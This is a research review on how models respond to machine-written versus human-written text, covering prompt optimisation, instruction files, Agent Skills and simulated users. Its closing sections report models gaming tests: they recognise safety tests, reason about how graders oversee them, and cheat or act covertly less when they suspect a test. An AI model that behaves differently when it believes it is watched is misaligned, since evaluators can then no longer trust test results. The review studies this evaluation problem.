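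Agents also need to choose their questions well. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per task when it was required to ask, and Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four. The two obtained similar amounts of information, because Claude usually explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that collects many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, it balanced necessary and unnecessary questions better than three other methods, on agents built from four different models. Kim and colleagues' results suggest a simpler rule for bug reports, which is to ask for the expected behavior if the user hasn't described it.

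In real sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, according to labels assigned by a model. Asking first would have avoided some of those corrections, but it would not have prevented ordinary coding mistakes.

Asking more questions would not always save time. Half of Claude Code's turns last about 20 seconds or less, and for a task that short it can be quicker to let the agent guess and then correct it. Questions are more likely to save time when an agent works alone for an hour, because a wrong guess at the start can spoil all the work that follows.

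## Instructions that models write for other models

One way to test whether models respond better to machine-style text is to reword a request, which made almost no difference on average for coding agents. Another is to compare instructions written by models with instructions written by people. If models respond best to the kind of text that models write, the model-written instructions should work better. Developers now have models write everything from one-line prompts to manuals for coding agents, so there is a fair amount of evidence on this, though few of the studies were designed to test it.

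The studies measure different outcomes: whether a model prefers a text when it has a choice, whether it follows the text, and whether it does better work because of it. The prediction is about doing better work.

### Searching for a better prompt

The best-known support comes from automatic prompt optimisation, in which software tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had one model propose instructions for a task and chose among them by how well another model performed when given them. Their Automatic Prompt Engineer matched or beat human annotators' instructions on all 24 tasks in one collection and 17 of 21 in another.

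*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described OPRO, a method that searches for better instructions in a loop. The software gives a model earlier instructions with their scores, the model writes new ones, and the software scores those and adds them to the list. One of the best instructions it found for school arithmetic was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." This reads more like advice from a patient teacher than a formal specification, so instructions written by models do not always sound machine-written.

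*GEPA* (2025) describes a widely used successor, in which a model also reads what went wrong. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, lay out its loop:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool of candidates. The choice favours prompts that do best on some of the validation tasks, even if their average is unremarkable.
2. Run the system with that prompt on a few training tasks.
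3. Show a model the full record of those attempts, with feedback on each, and have it write a revised prompt.
4. Test the revision on the same few tasks. If it does better, test it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, keep the prompt with the best validation score.

GEPA beat a reinforcement learning method by 6% on average across six tasks, using up to 35 times fewer attempts. Both methods are automatic, and this comparison doesn't include prompts written by people.

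Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two recent models, starting from one-line prompts. On 250 mathematics problems, GEPA raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 85.2% to 90.8%. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, neither GEPA nor a second optimiser found a better one. The gains over one-line prompts are therefore weak evidence that GEPA outperforms a careful human author. However, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts for evaluating a support agent were more accurate than manually engineered ones on every task.

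### What selection contributes

Suppose that people and models write equally good prompts, with true scores that average 70 and have a standard deviation of 3. A person who writes one prompt will score 70 on average, while an optimiser that picks the best of 20 will score about 75.6. The extra 5.6 points come from choosing among 20 scored prompts, and a person who did the same with the same test set would gain just as much. To show that a difference in scores is due to who wrote the prompts, a study would have to give people and models equal numbers of scored attempts.

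The measured gain also tends to exaggerate the real one, because some prompts get lucky on the tasks used for scoring. If an optimiser tests $k$ candidates on $n$ tasks and all of them are exactly as good as the original prompt, the best will still appear to gain roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a candidate's score and the original's. Giummarra and colleagues applied this to SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions. It had made 20 scored attempts on 50 mathematics problems, with $\sigma = 0.24$. The formula, which is only a rough guide, gives 8.3 percentage points, and a simulation gave a median of 6.2. SkillOpt's apparent gain was 6.0 points, and on new problems it shrank to 0.4.

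Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found the same problem when they looked for prompts that help a model with the group of examples it handles worst. In a test of detecting toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts, most of them from optimisers, raised the worst group's score by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that chance alone would give the best of 36. On a benchmark for detecting contradictions between sentences, the gain did exceed chance.

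They also gave two other models four optimised prompts that had clearly helped Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the search, with the group on which it initially did worst. None of the gains carried over, and some turned into clear losses. The prompts seem to have suited Gemma in particular, since prompts that worked because their register was easy for all models should have helped the other two as well.

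Optimised prompts also tend to contain more information. *GFlowPO* (2026) compares its optimised prompts with short manual ones and notes that the search used the training examples to infer rules that the manual prompts left implicit. The optimised prompt in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) included a block of "Known Benchmark Facts". With the memorised answers deleted, it kept about 57% of its gain, and the rest could be due to chance. The shortened version is the optimiser's prompt with parts removed, so it doesn't show what a person would have written, although the paper calls it hand-written.

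### Whether familiar wording works better

Perplexity, the measure of how surprising a text is to a model, offers a more direct way to test the effect of wording. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in seven would have a perplexity of 7.

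In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) wrote a few prompts by hand for each task, then created variants by having GPT-3 paraphrase the prompts and by translating them into another language and back. Over a wide range of tasks, prompts with lower perplexity tended to perform better, and choosing those with the lowest perplexity worked consistently well.

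If this is still true, it could explain the predicted effect, since models generally assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human text. But the study shows a correlation, and clarity can make a prompt both more probable and more effective. The study also compares reasonable prompts for the same task, so it doesn't imply that a fluent prompt that leaves out a fact would work better than a clumsy one that includes it.

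It is unclear whether the finding still holds, because direct retests on recent models are hard to find and models have become much better at following instructions since 2022. The RealSWE results on casual wording suggest that the effect is now small, at least in coding, but Kim and colleagues did not measure perplexity.

### Choosing between human and machine descriptions

The evidence that models *prefer* machine-written text is stronger. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues showed models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked them to recommend one. The items were 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, each wrote descriptions and judged the descriptions written by all five.

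A preference for machine text would be unremarkable if the machine text were better, so the researchers took several precautions. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models wrote an abstract from the full text and were told to match the length of the original, because otherwise their abstracts were two to three times as long. The control was weaker for films, where the models wrote a plot summary from only the title and year. The researchers presented every pair in both orders.

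The researchers also had research assistants choose between the descriptions without knowing who had written them, and counted only a preference beyond the assistants' own as bias. These are the percentages of choices that went to the machine-written description:

| Item | GPT-4's text, human judges | GPT-4's text, model judges | GPT-3.5's text, human judges | GPT-3.5's text, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
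| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

The gap for products is very large. For papers, where length was also roughly matched, it is 17 points with GPT-4's abstracts and 11 with GPT-3.5's. The human figures are rough because there were only 13 assistants, six for each kind of item, and they were not actual shoppers or researchers choosing papers for their own work.

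Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed models' choices between texts to test whether they favour their own writing or machine writing in general. After allowing for how attractive each model's text was and how much each judge liked machine text, he estimated that a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). All five models acting as judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but his figures come from the original researchers' public data.

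He also found that models often chose by position alone, doing so for 40% of the items in the median run with usable records. Showing each pair in both orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%, so the underlying preference may be stronger than the table suggests.

There is evidence from hiring that models favour their own text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, tested models that screen CVs. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred CVs they had generated to those written by people or other models, even when the content was of equal quality. The abstract puts the bias at 68% to 88%.

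The cause is also in dispute. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, doubted that the models were recognising AI authorship, since nothing in the experiment identified the author. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accepted that the models might be reacting only to style, but argued that this would harm people just as much, because a description's style is no evidence that the product is good. Perplexity may be part of the explanation. In a 2024 paper that Żatuchin cites, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri showed that model judges score low-perplexity text higher, whoever wrote it.

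### Instruction files for coding agents

Choosing a well-described product is very different from completing a task with a well-written instruction. Coding agents provide a better test, because either a developer or a model can write a project's file of standing instructions. The file, often called AGENTS.md, explains how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Companies that make agents recommend such files, and many agents have a command for writing one.

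Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, assembled 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had supplied their own files. Four models, each in a coding agent, attempted every task with no file, with a file that the agent had generated, and with the developers' file. These are the percentages of tasks they completed:

| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
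|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

The developers' files beat the model-written ones by 4.2 points, the opposite of what the prediction implies, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.038). However, neither kind of file was reliably better or worse than no file. On another 300 tasks, from SWE-bench, model-written files changed the average by only half a point.

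The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code. Model-written files raised the cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, without raising the success rate. (The evidence on cost is mixed, as *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study in which the files made agents more efficient.)

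Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the model-written files mostly repeated a project's existing documentation, so they deleted the documentation and reran three of the four models. Model-written files now improved results by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The wording of the model-written files had not changed, so their earlier disadvantage probably came from a lack of new information. An agent can only summarise what it finds, so it can't add the unrecorded knowledge that developers can.

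In another part of the study, a model rewrote SWE-bench's issue descriptions in a standard format, and the success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 30.3% to 46.9% for Qwen3-30B-Coder. The model that wrote the new descriptions had seen the correct patch and had been told to specify the desired behaviour precisely without giving away the solution. It therefore had information that the people reporting the faults lacked, so these gains are not clear evidence that models respond better to a machine-written style.

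### Skills from experts and from agents

An agent can also load an Agent Skill, a folder containing a written procedure for a particular kind of work and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Skills help on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, hand-picked Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

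For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own Skills. In one session, the agent studied the task and wrote a Skill without solving it. In a second session, a fresh copy attempted the task with only that Skill. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Agent | No Skills | Its own Skills | Hand-picked Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
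| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents did worse with Skills they had written themselves than with none, but much of the drop has little to do with how the instructions read. In ten of the 12 attempts by Codex and Gemini CLI that the researchers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the generated Skill. In Claude Code, writing the Skill sometimes took up the time meant for the task. One agent produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task yet.

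Other failures did come from the content. A Skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object stated that the measurements were in millimetres and included a conversion. The second agent ran the script without question and got a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The hand-picked Skill warned against that very assumption. (The assumption was not absurd, since the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept it.)

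The hand-picked Skills also benefited from selection, as optimised prompts do. Li and colleagues took them from the best-rated quarter of available Skills and rejected tasks on which Skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence for Skills comes from cases where someone has picked the right one for the task. It is also uncertain whether people wrote the hand-picked Skills, because contributors could take them from public collections and Li and colleagues' checks for machine-written text covered the task instructions. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of expertise and careful selection than for the value of human wording.

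Longer Skills were not better. The most compact Skills added 19.0 points and those of standard length added 21.5, but the most comprehensive added only 0.7. That last figure is uncertain because it comes from just five tasks.

### How a model's guesses become rules

In *I Finally Understand Why LLMs Suck at Writing Prompts*, Mike Caulfield offers a practitioner's explanation of why model-written prompts become bloated. He uses models to classify films for his research project, plot.fyi. One of his prompts asked for films with an "old dark house" plot, in which people gather at an isolated property and a mystery follows. A model's version ran to several paragraphs and required the guests to confront, investigate or solve the mystery. That would exclude dozens of films in which a detective arrives and the guests are only suspects.

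Too much detail can also cause the wrong films to be tagged. Caulfield wanted to tag films that resemble those of Chris Columbus, who directed *Home Alone*. Claude wrote a prompt listing features such as sentimental family entertainment and cosy suburban settings, and the resulting tag covered about one in ten films in his collection. When he later had Claude reconsider each tagged film, it couldn't make a defensible case for two out of three. He reports getting better results by simply asking whether a film is reminiscent of the director's work.

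Caulfield distinguishes a contract prompt, which states what the person wants, from an intermediate prompt, which contains the model's working guesses about how to find it. A model can drop its own guess if it proves wrong, but once the guess is in the contract prompt, the next model treats it as a requirement. He thinks models write intermediate prompts when people ask for contract prompts.

This is one person's experience with one kind of task, and his claim that the habit comes from how models are built to reason is speculation. But the pattern fits the mistaken unit conversion in *SkillsBench*, where the second agent treated the first agent's guess as fact. It also resembles image-prompt rewriters that add details nobody requested.

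### Preferring, following and succeeding

A model's preference between two descriptions can depend on style alone, because it only has to pick one. To follow an instruction, an agent has to notice it and be able to carry it out, and agents did both with AGENTS.md files, whether people or models wrote them. To succeed, the agent also needs the instruction to be correct and to contain information it would not have worked out anyway. The agent given the millimetre conversion failed because it followed that instruction.

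This explains how models can strongly favour machine-written text and still gain so little from machine-written instructions. The instructions that did help came from models with useful information, such as scores from earlier attempts, a view of the correct patch, or documentation that the second agent could no longer read. Without such information, models' instructions worked no better than people's, and sometimes worse.

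Machine wording could still have a modest benefit that isn't visible in these results, because the files differed in content as well as authorship. Researchers could test for this by having a model reword the developers' AGENTS.md files without adding or removing facts, then running the same agents with both versions. They would need more than the 138 tasks in that study, where the 2.4-point advantage of the developers' files over no file could easily have been chance (p = 0.21).

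## Tests in which a model plays the user

A customer-service agent has to get the facts from a person over several messages, whereas a coding agent can read its instruction file in one go. Testing this with real people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a user simulator, a model that plays the user. Medical researchers use simulated patients in the same way. If simulated users are easier to deal with than people, an agent will do better in tests than with real users, and an agent that practises with them will learn to serve customers who are easier than real ones.

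### How tau-bench works

Tau-bench, a widely used 2024 test of customer-service agents, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. For each task, a model receives written instructions for playing a customer. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

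The agent can't see these instructions. It has the company's rules and can use tools to look up and change database records. The simulator writes a message, the agent replies or uses a tool, and they continue until the simulator ends the conversation.

As Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a program then checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent's messages contain any information the customer had to find out. The agent must pass both checks and gets no partial credit, so if the customer forgets to mention the thermostat, the agent fails however well it handled the keyboard.

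### People in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults through Prolific to play the customers, in three separate groups that each covered all 165 tasks. Then 31 models played the same customers. The agent in the main experiment was always GPT-5.2, so only the user changed.

The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, passing up to 77.8%.

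One task involved returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the same facts in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and later specified a refund method. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

When GPT-4o played the user, 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. It used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% of people's. People also complained more. When an agent pulled up the wrong flight reservation, one person simply repeated that it was wrong. On the same task, GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right reservation number and told the agent to add three bags to the booking the agent had found.

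Zhou and colleagues combined such differences into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It has four behavioural parts: style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user asks for or expresses uncertainty about things, and how the user reacts when something goes wrong. Each part averages several measures. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

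$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For GPT-4o, politeness therefore scores 48 and the share of very short messages scores 7. An exact match would score 100.

The index also has a part for outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people at each level. They called this the expected calibration error, or ECE. The last part comes from a survey about the conversation, covering matters such as whether the agent succeeded and whether it felt human. People and models rated the same conversations, and MAE is the average difference between their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. With $D_1$ to $D_4$ for the behavioural scores, the whole index is

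$$\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+100(1-\text{MAE})}{6}.$$

The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 despite getting only 45.1 on style. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users, except within OpenAI's GPT series. The models also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated how humanlike people found the agent by 55% of the rating scale.

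Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% fits that conclusion, but some of it may come from the participants, who were following written instructions for an errand that wasn't their own and could misread or forget part of them. Someone returning their own air purifier would be less likely to make such mistakes. People also rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful, so some of these failures might not have bothered a real customer.

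The comparison doesn't isolate wording either. Both kinds of user started with the same facts, but the simulators revealed them sooner, expressed them more politely and probably made fewer mistakes. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers could have another model rewrite each of the simulator's messages in a terse, casual style before it reaches the agent.

### Participants in four countries

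Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the simulator, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone comparing two agents could easily mistake a 9-point difference for a difference in ability. The newer simulator may be more capable, or its training data may have included the benchmark.

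They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on every shop task. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks with the same agent.

The agent passed 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50.0% with the simulator. The differences were larger when tasks were grouped by difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent always failed with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, its success rate fell from 60% with the simulator to 39.0% with people.

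The result for the hardest tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row ($0.8^5$). The tasks picked for having five failures therefore include some that the agent failed through bad luck, and it would do better on these in any new attempt, whoever played the customer. Such bad luck can't readily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, although that level contained only three tasks.

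The simulator's accuracy also depended on which group of people it simulated. The last column below shows the average gap, across the six levels, between the agent's success with the simulator and its success with that group.

| Participants | Success with people (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
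| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, African American English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Among the younger participants, the simulator was least accurate for speakers of African American English and for Indians. The differences between countries are somewhat uncertain because each group had only about 40 people and around 27 conversations at each level. With samples that small, even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of roughly 7 points by chance. The countries' success rates did not differ significantly.

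The evidence for a difference between the two American groups is much stronger. The difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, though one of the two groups had only 22 people that age.

Factors other than dialect could also explain the difference, because all the speakers of African American English were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were white. The two groups' messages were nearly equal in length and politeness. The agent chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American English, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. This gap could come from the agent misunderstanding people's wording or from what they told it.

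### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that simulated users were far more polite than people. Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated users were wordier, but Seshadri and colleagues found that messages were similar in length, averaging 13.4 words for the simulator and between 11 and 15 for the groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues had removed hints about the customer's personality from the instructions and supplied an opening sentence, which may have made people and simulators more alike.

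The larger disagreement is over whether simulators overstate agents' performance. Zhou and colleagues found that most do, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions and only a small difference on average. This may be partly because Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulator. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's outcomes were off by 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points separating the groups of people, though it scored a poor 31.5 on style.

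A simulator can evidently write unlike a person and still predict fairly well how often an agent will succeed. Among the 12 general-purpose simulators in Zhou and colleagues' main results, style scores are only weakly correlated with outcome errors (−0.14, calculated from the published figures). This fits the coding results, in which casual wording mattered much less than missing information, but the evidence is inconclusive because the sample is small and the simulators differ in many other ways.

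Human users also cause a larger share of failures than simulated users do. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. A developer who studies only simulated failures would therefore work on the agent's own errors and could neglect training it to notice when a customer has left something out.

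People also give information gradually outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by people with 1,856 by simulated users, all about planning trips or meals, choosing gifts, or learning a skill. People more often worked through the problem step by step. Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two sets covered different numbers of tasks and used partly different assistants, so the comparison is less controlled than those on tau-bench.

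### Telling a simulator to act naturally

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. These are the percentages of messages with each feature:

| Feature | People | Usual instructions | Told to act like a person |
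|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| An em dash or en dash | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The simulator's messages became less polite, but they expressed too much uncertainty, showed less emotion and contained even more dashes. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its outcomes moved further from people's.

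Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite phrases only once or twice in a conversation. The simulator then predicted outcomes better for Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American English, but worse for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a name and a home city in the relevant country improved the predictions for India, barely changed them for Nigeria and worsened them for Kenya. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each task had only five simulated runs.

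### Models trained to imitate users

Chat models learn to write good answers, which prepares them poorly to play a user who might type only "not sure". Some researchers have therefore trained models specifically to imitate users or to sound human. Zhou and colleagues tested four of these models, including UserLM-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

The agent passed fewer tasks with all four models playing the user than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions, rather than to realistic users being harder to serve. UserLM-8B sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. It put nearly twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each message as people did, and it expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% of people's.

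The simulator's overall index was 62.0, and its style score of 30.8 was lower than that of most general-purpose models. On this test, it neither wrote like the participants nor kept to its role well. A good simulator has to do both. An agent's score is not very informative if it is low because the simulator was confused or high because the simulator was obliging.

These results don't rule out training simulators on human messages. UserLM-8B is much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and Zhou and colleagues did not train any simulator on customer-service conversations. In a different setting, assistants trained with a simulator that had been tuned on human messages did better in real conversations.

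### Safety tests that models recognise

Developers also test how models behave in situations that would be dangerous or rare in real use, such as an opportunity to cheat or to hide something from a supervisor. Models write some of these scenarios, and people write others. A model might behave differently if it recognises that a scenario is a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

Models now very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that several properties people rely on to oversee agents were weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon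 wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The 96% may include runs in which the model was unsure, and it would be easier to interpret alongside the rate in ordinary use.

OpenAI has made such a comparison for an older model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way of testing models on real conversations. They take a conversation that someone had with an earlier ChatGPT model, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. The user's words are real, but the user never sees the new reply.

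The researchers ran GPT-5.2 on these replayed conversations and on conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each conversation as a test or real use. Other monitors checked the original model's reasoning for unprompted remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone is grading or overseeing it). The figures are percentages of conversations.

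| Conversations | Judged a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test unprompted | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100.00 | 0.00 | 29.06 |
| AIME (a school mathematics competition) | 99.93 | 0.00 | 1.46 |

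The replayed conversations passed for real use about as often as real conversations did, while the conventional tests were almost always recognized as tests. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 could identify every SWE-bench task as a test, but it never brought up alignment tests while solving those tasks.

### Recognising the style or the situation

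The detector can't have relied mainly on machine-written style to recognize these tests, because people wrote the bug reports in SWE-bench and the questions in AIME, and it identified nearly all of them as tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests fit this explanation too, since most came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

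Other models have identified the story itself as unlikely. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. A scenario in which an office assistant finds proof of fraud and the password to the company's bank account within three emails would be suspicious whether a person or a model wrote it.

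When a model writes the test, style could still be another clue that the user is simulated. In Zhou and colleagues' persona experiment, 59% of the simulator's messages contained a dash, compared with 1.7% of people's. If half of all conversations were simulated, a single message with a dash would raise the probability that the user was simulated from 50% to 97% ($59/(59+1.7)$). These figures don't show whether models use style this way.

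Rewriting a scenario in casual language would remove the stylistic clues that it is a test, but it would not make an absurd plot more plausible. Researchers could separate the effects of style and plot by writing a plausible and an implausible scenario, each in both human and machine style, and asking models which ones are tests.

Work on simulated tools suggests that machine-generated text can be convincing if the model writing it has the right information. When an agent in a replayed coding session runs a command, the original computer system is no longer available, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the output. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator also had the original session, the project's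 code as it stood at the time, records of similar commands and read-only access to network services. A model wrote the output in both cases, so most of the improvement came from better information. However, command output has a fairly fixed style, and a person's messages may be harder to imitate.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This awareness is expected to make a model behave better. Hobbhahn (2025) reported this pattern in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research. Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

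OpenAI found that tests can also make models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might work around a restriction that it would otherwise respect.

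A small experiment with a newer model seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered a chance to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison uses a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line also hints at what the test measures, so the result may be another effect of knowing the test's purpose.

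Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness of being tested often affects what its recent models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's figures for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

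These studies concern what a model believes about its situation. None of them rewrote a machine-style scenario in human style while keeping its facts the same, so they don't show that more natural prose would change a model's behaviour.

More realistic tests seem to predict behaviour better. Williams and colleagues used replayed conversations to forecast whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common in a new model. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed substantially, the forecasts were right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. The replayed conversations probably did better because they were a representative sample, not because of their human wording. The challenging prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had picked them because they had caused trouble before.

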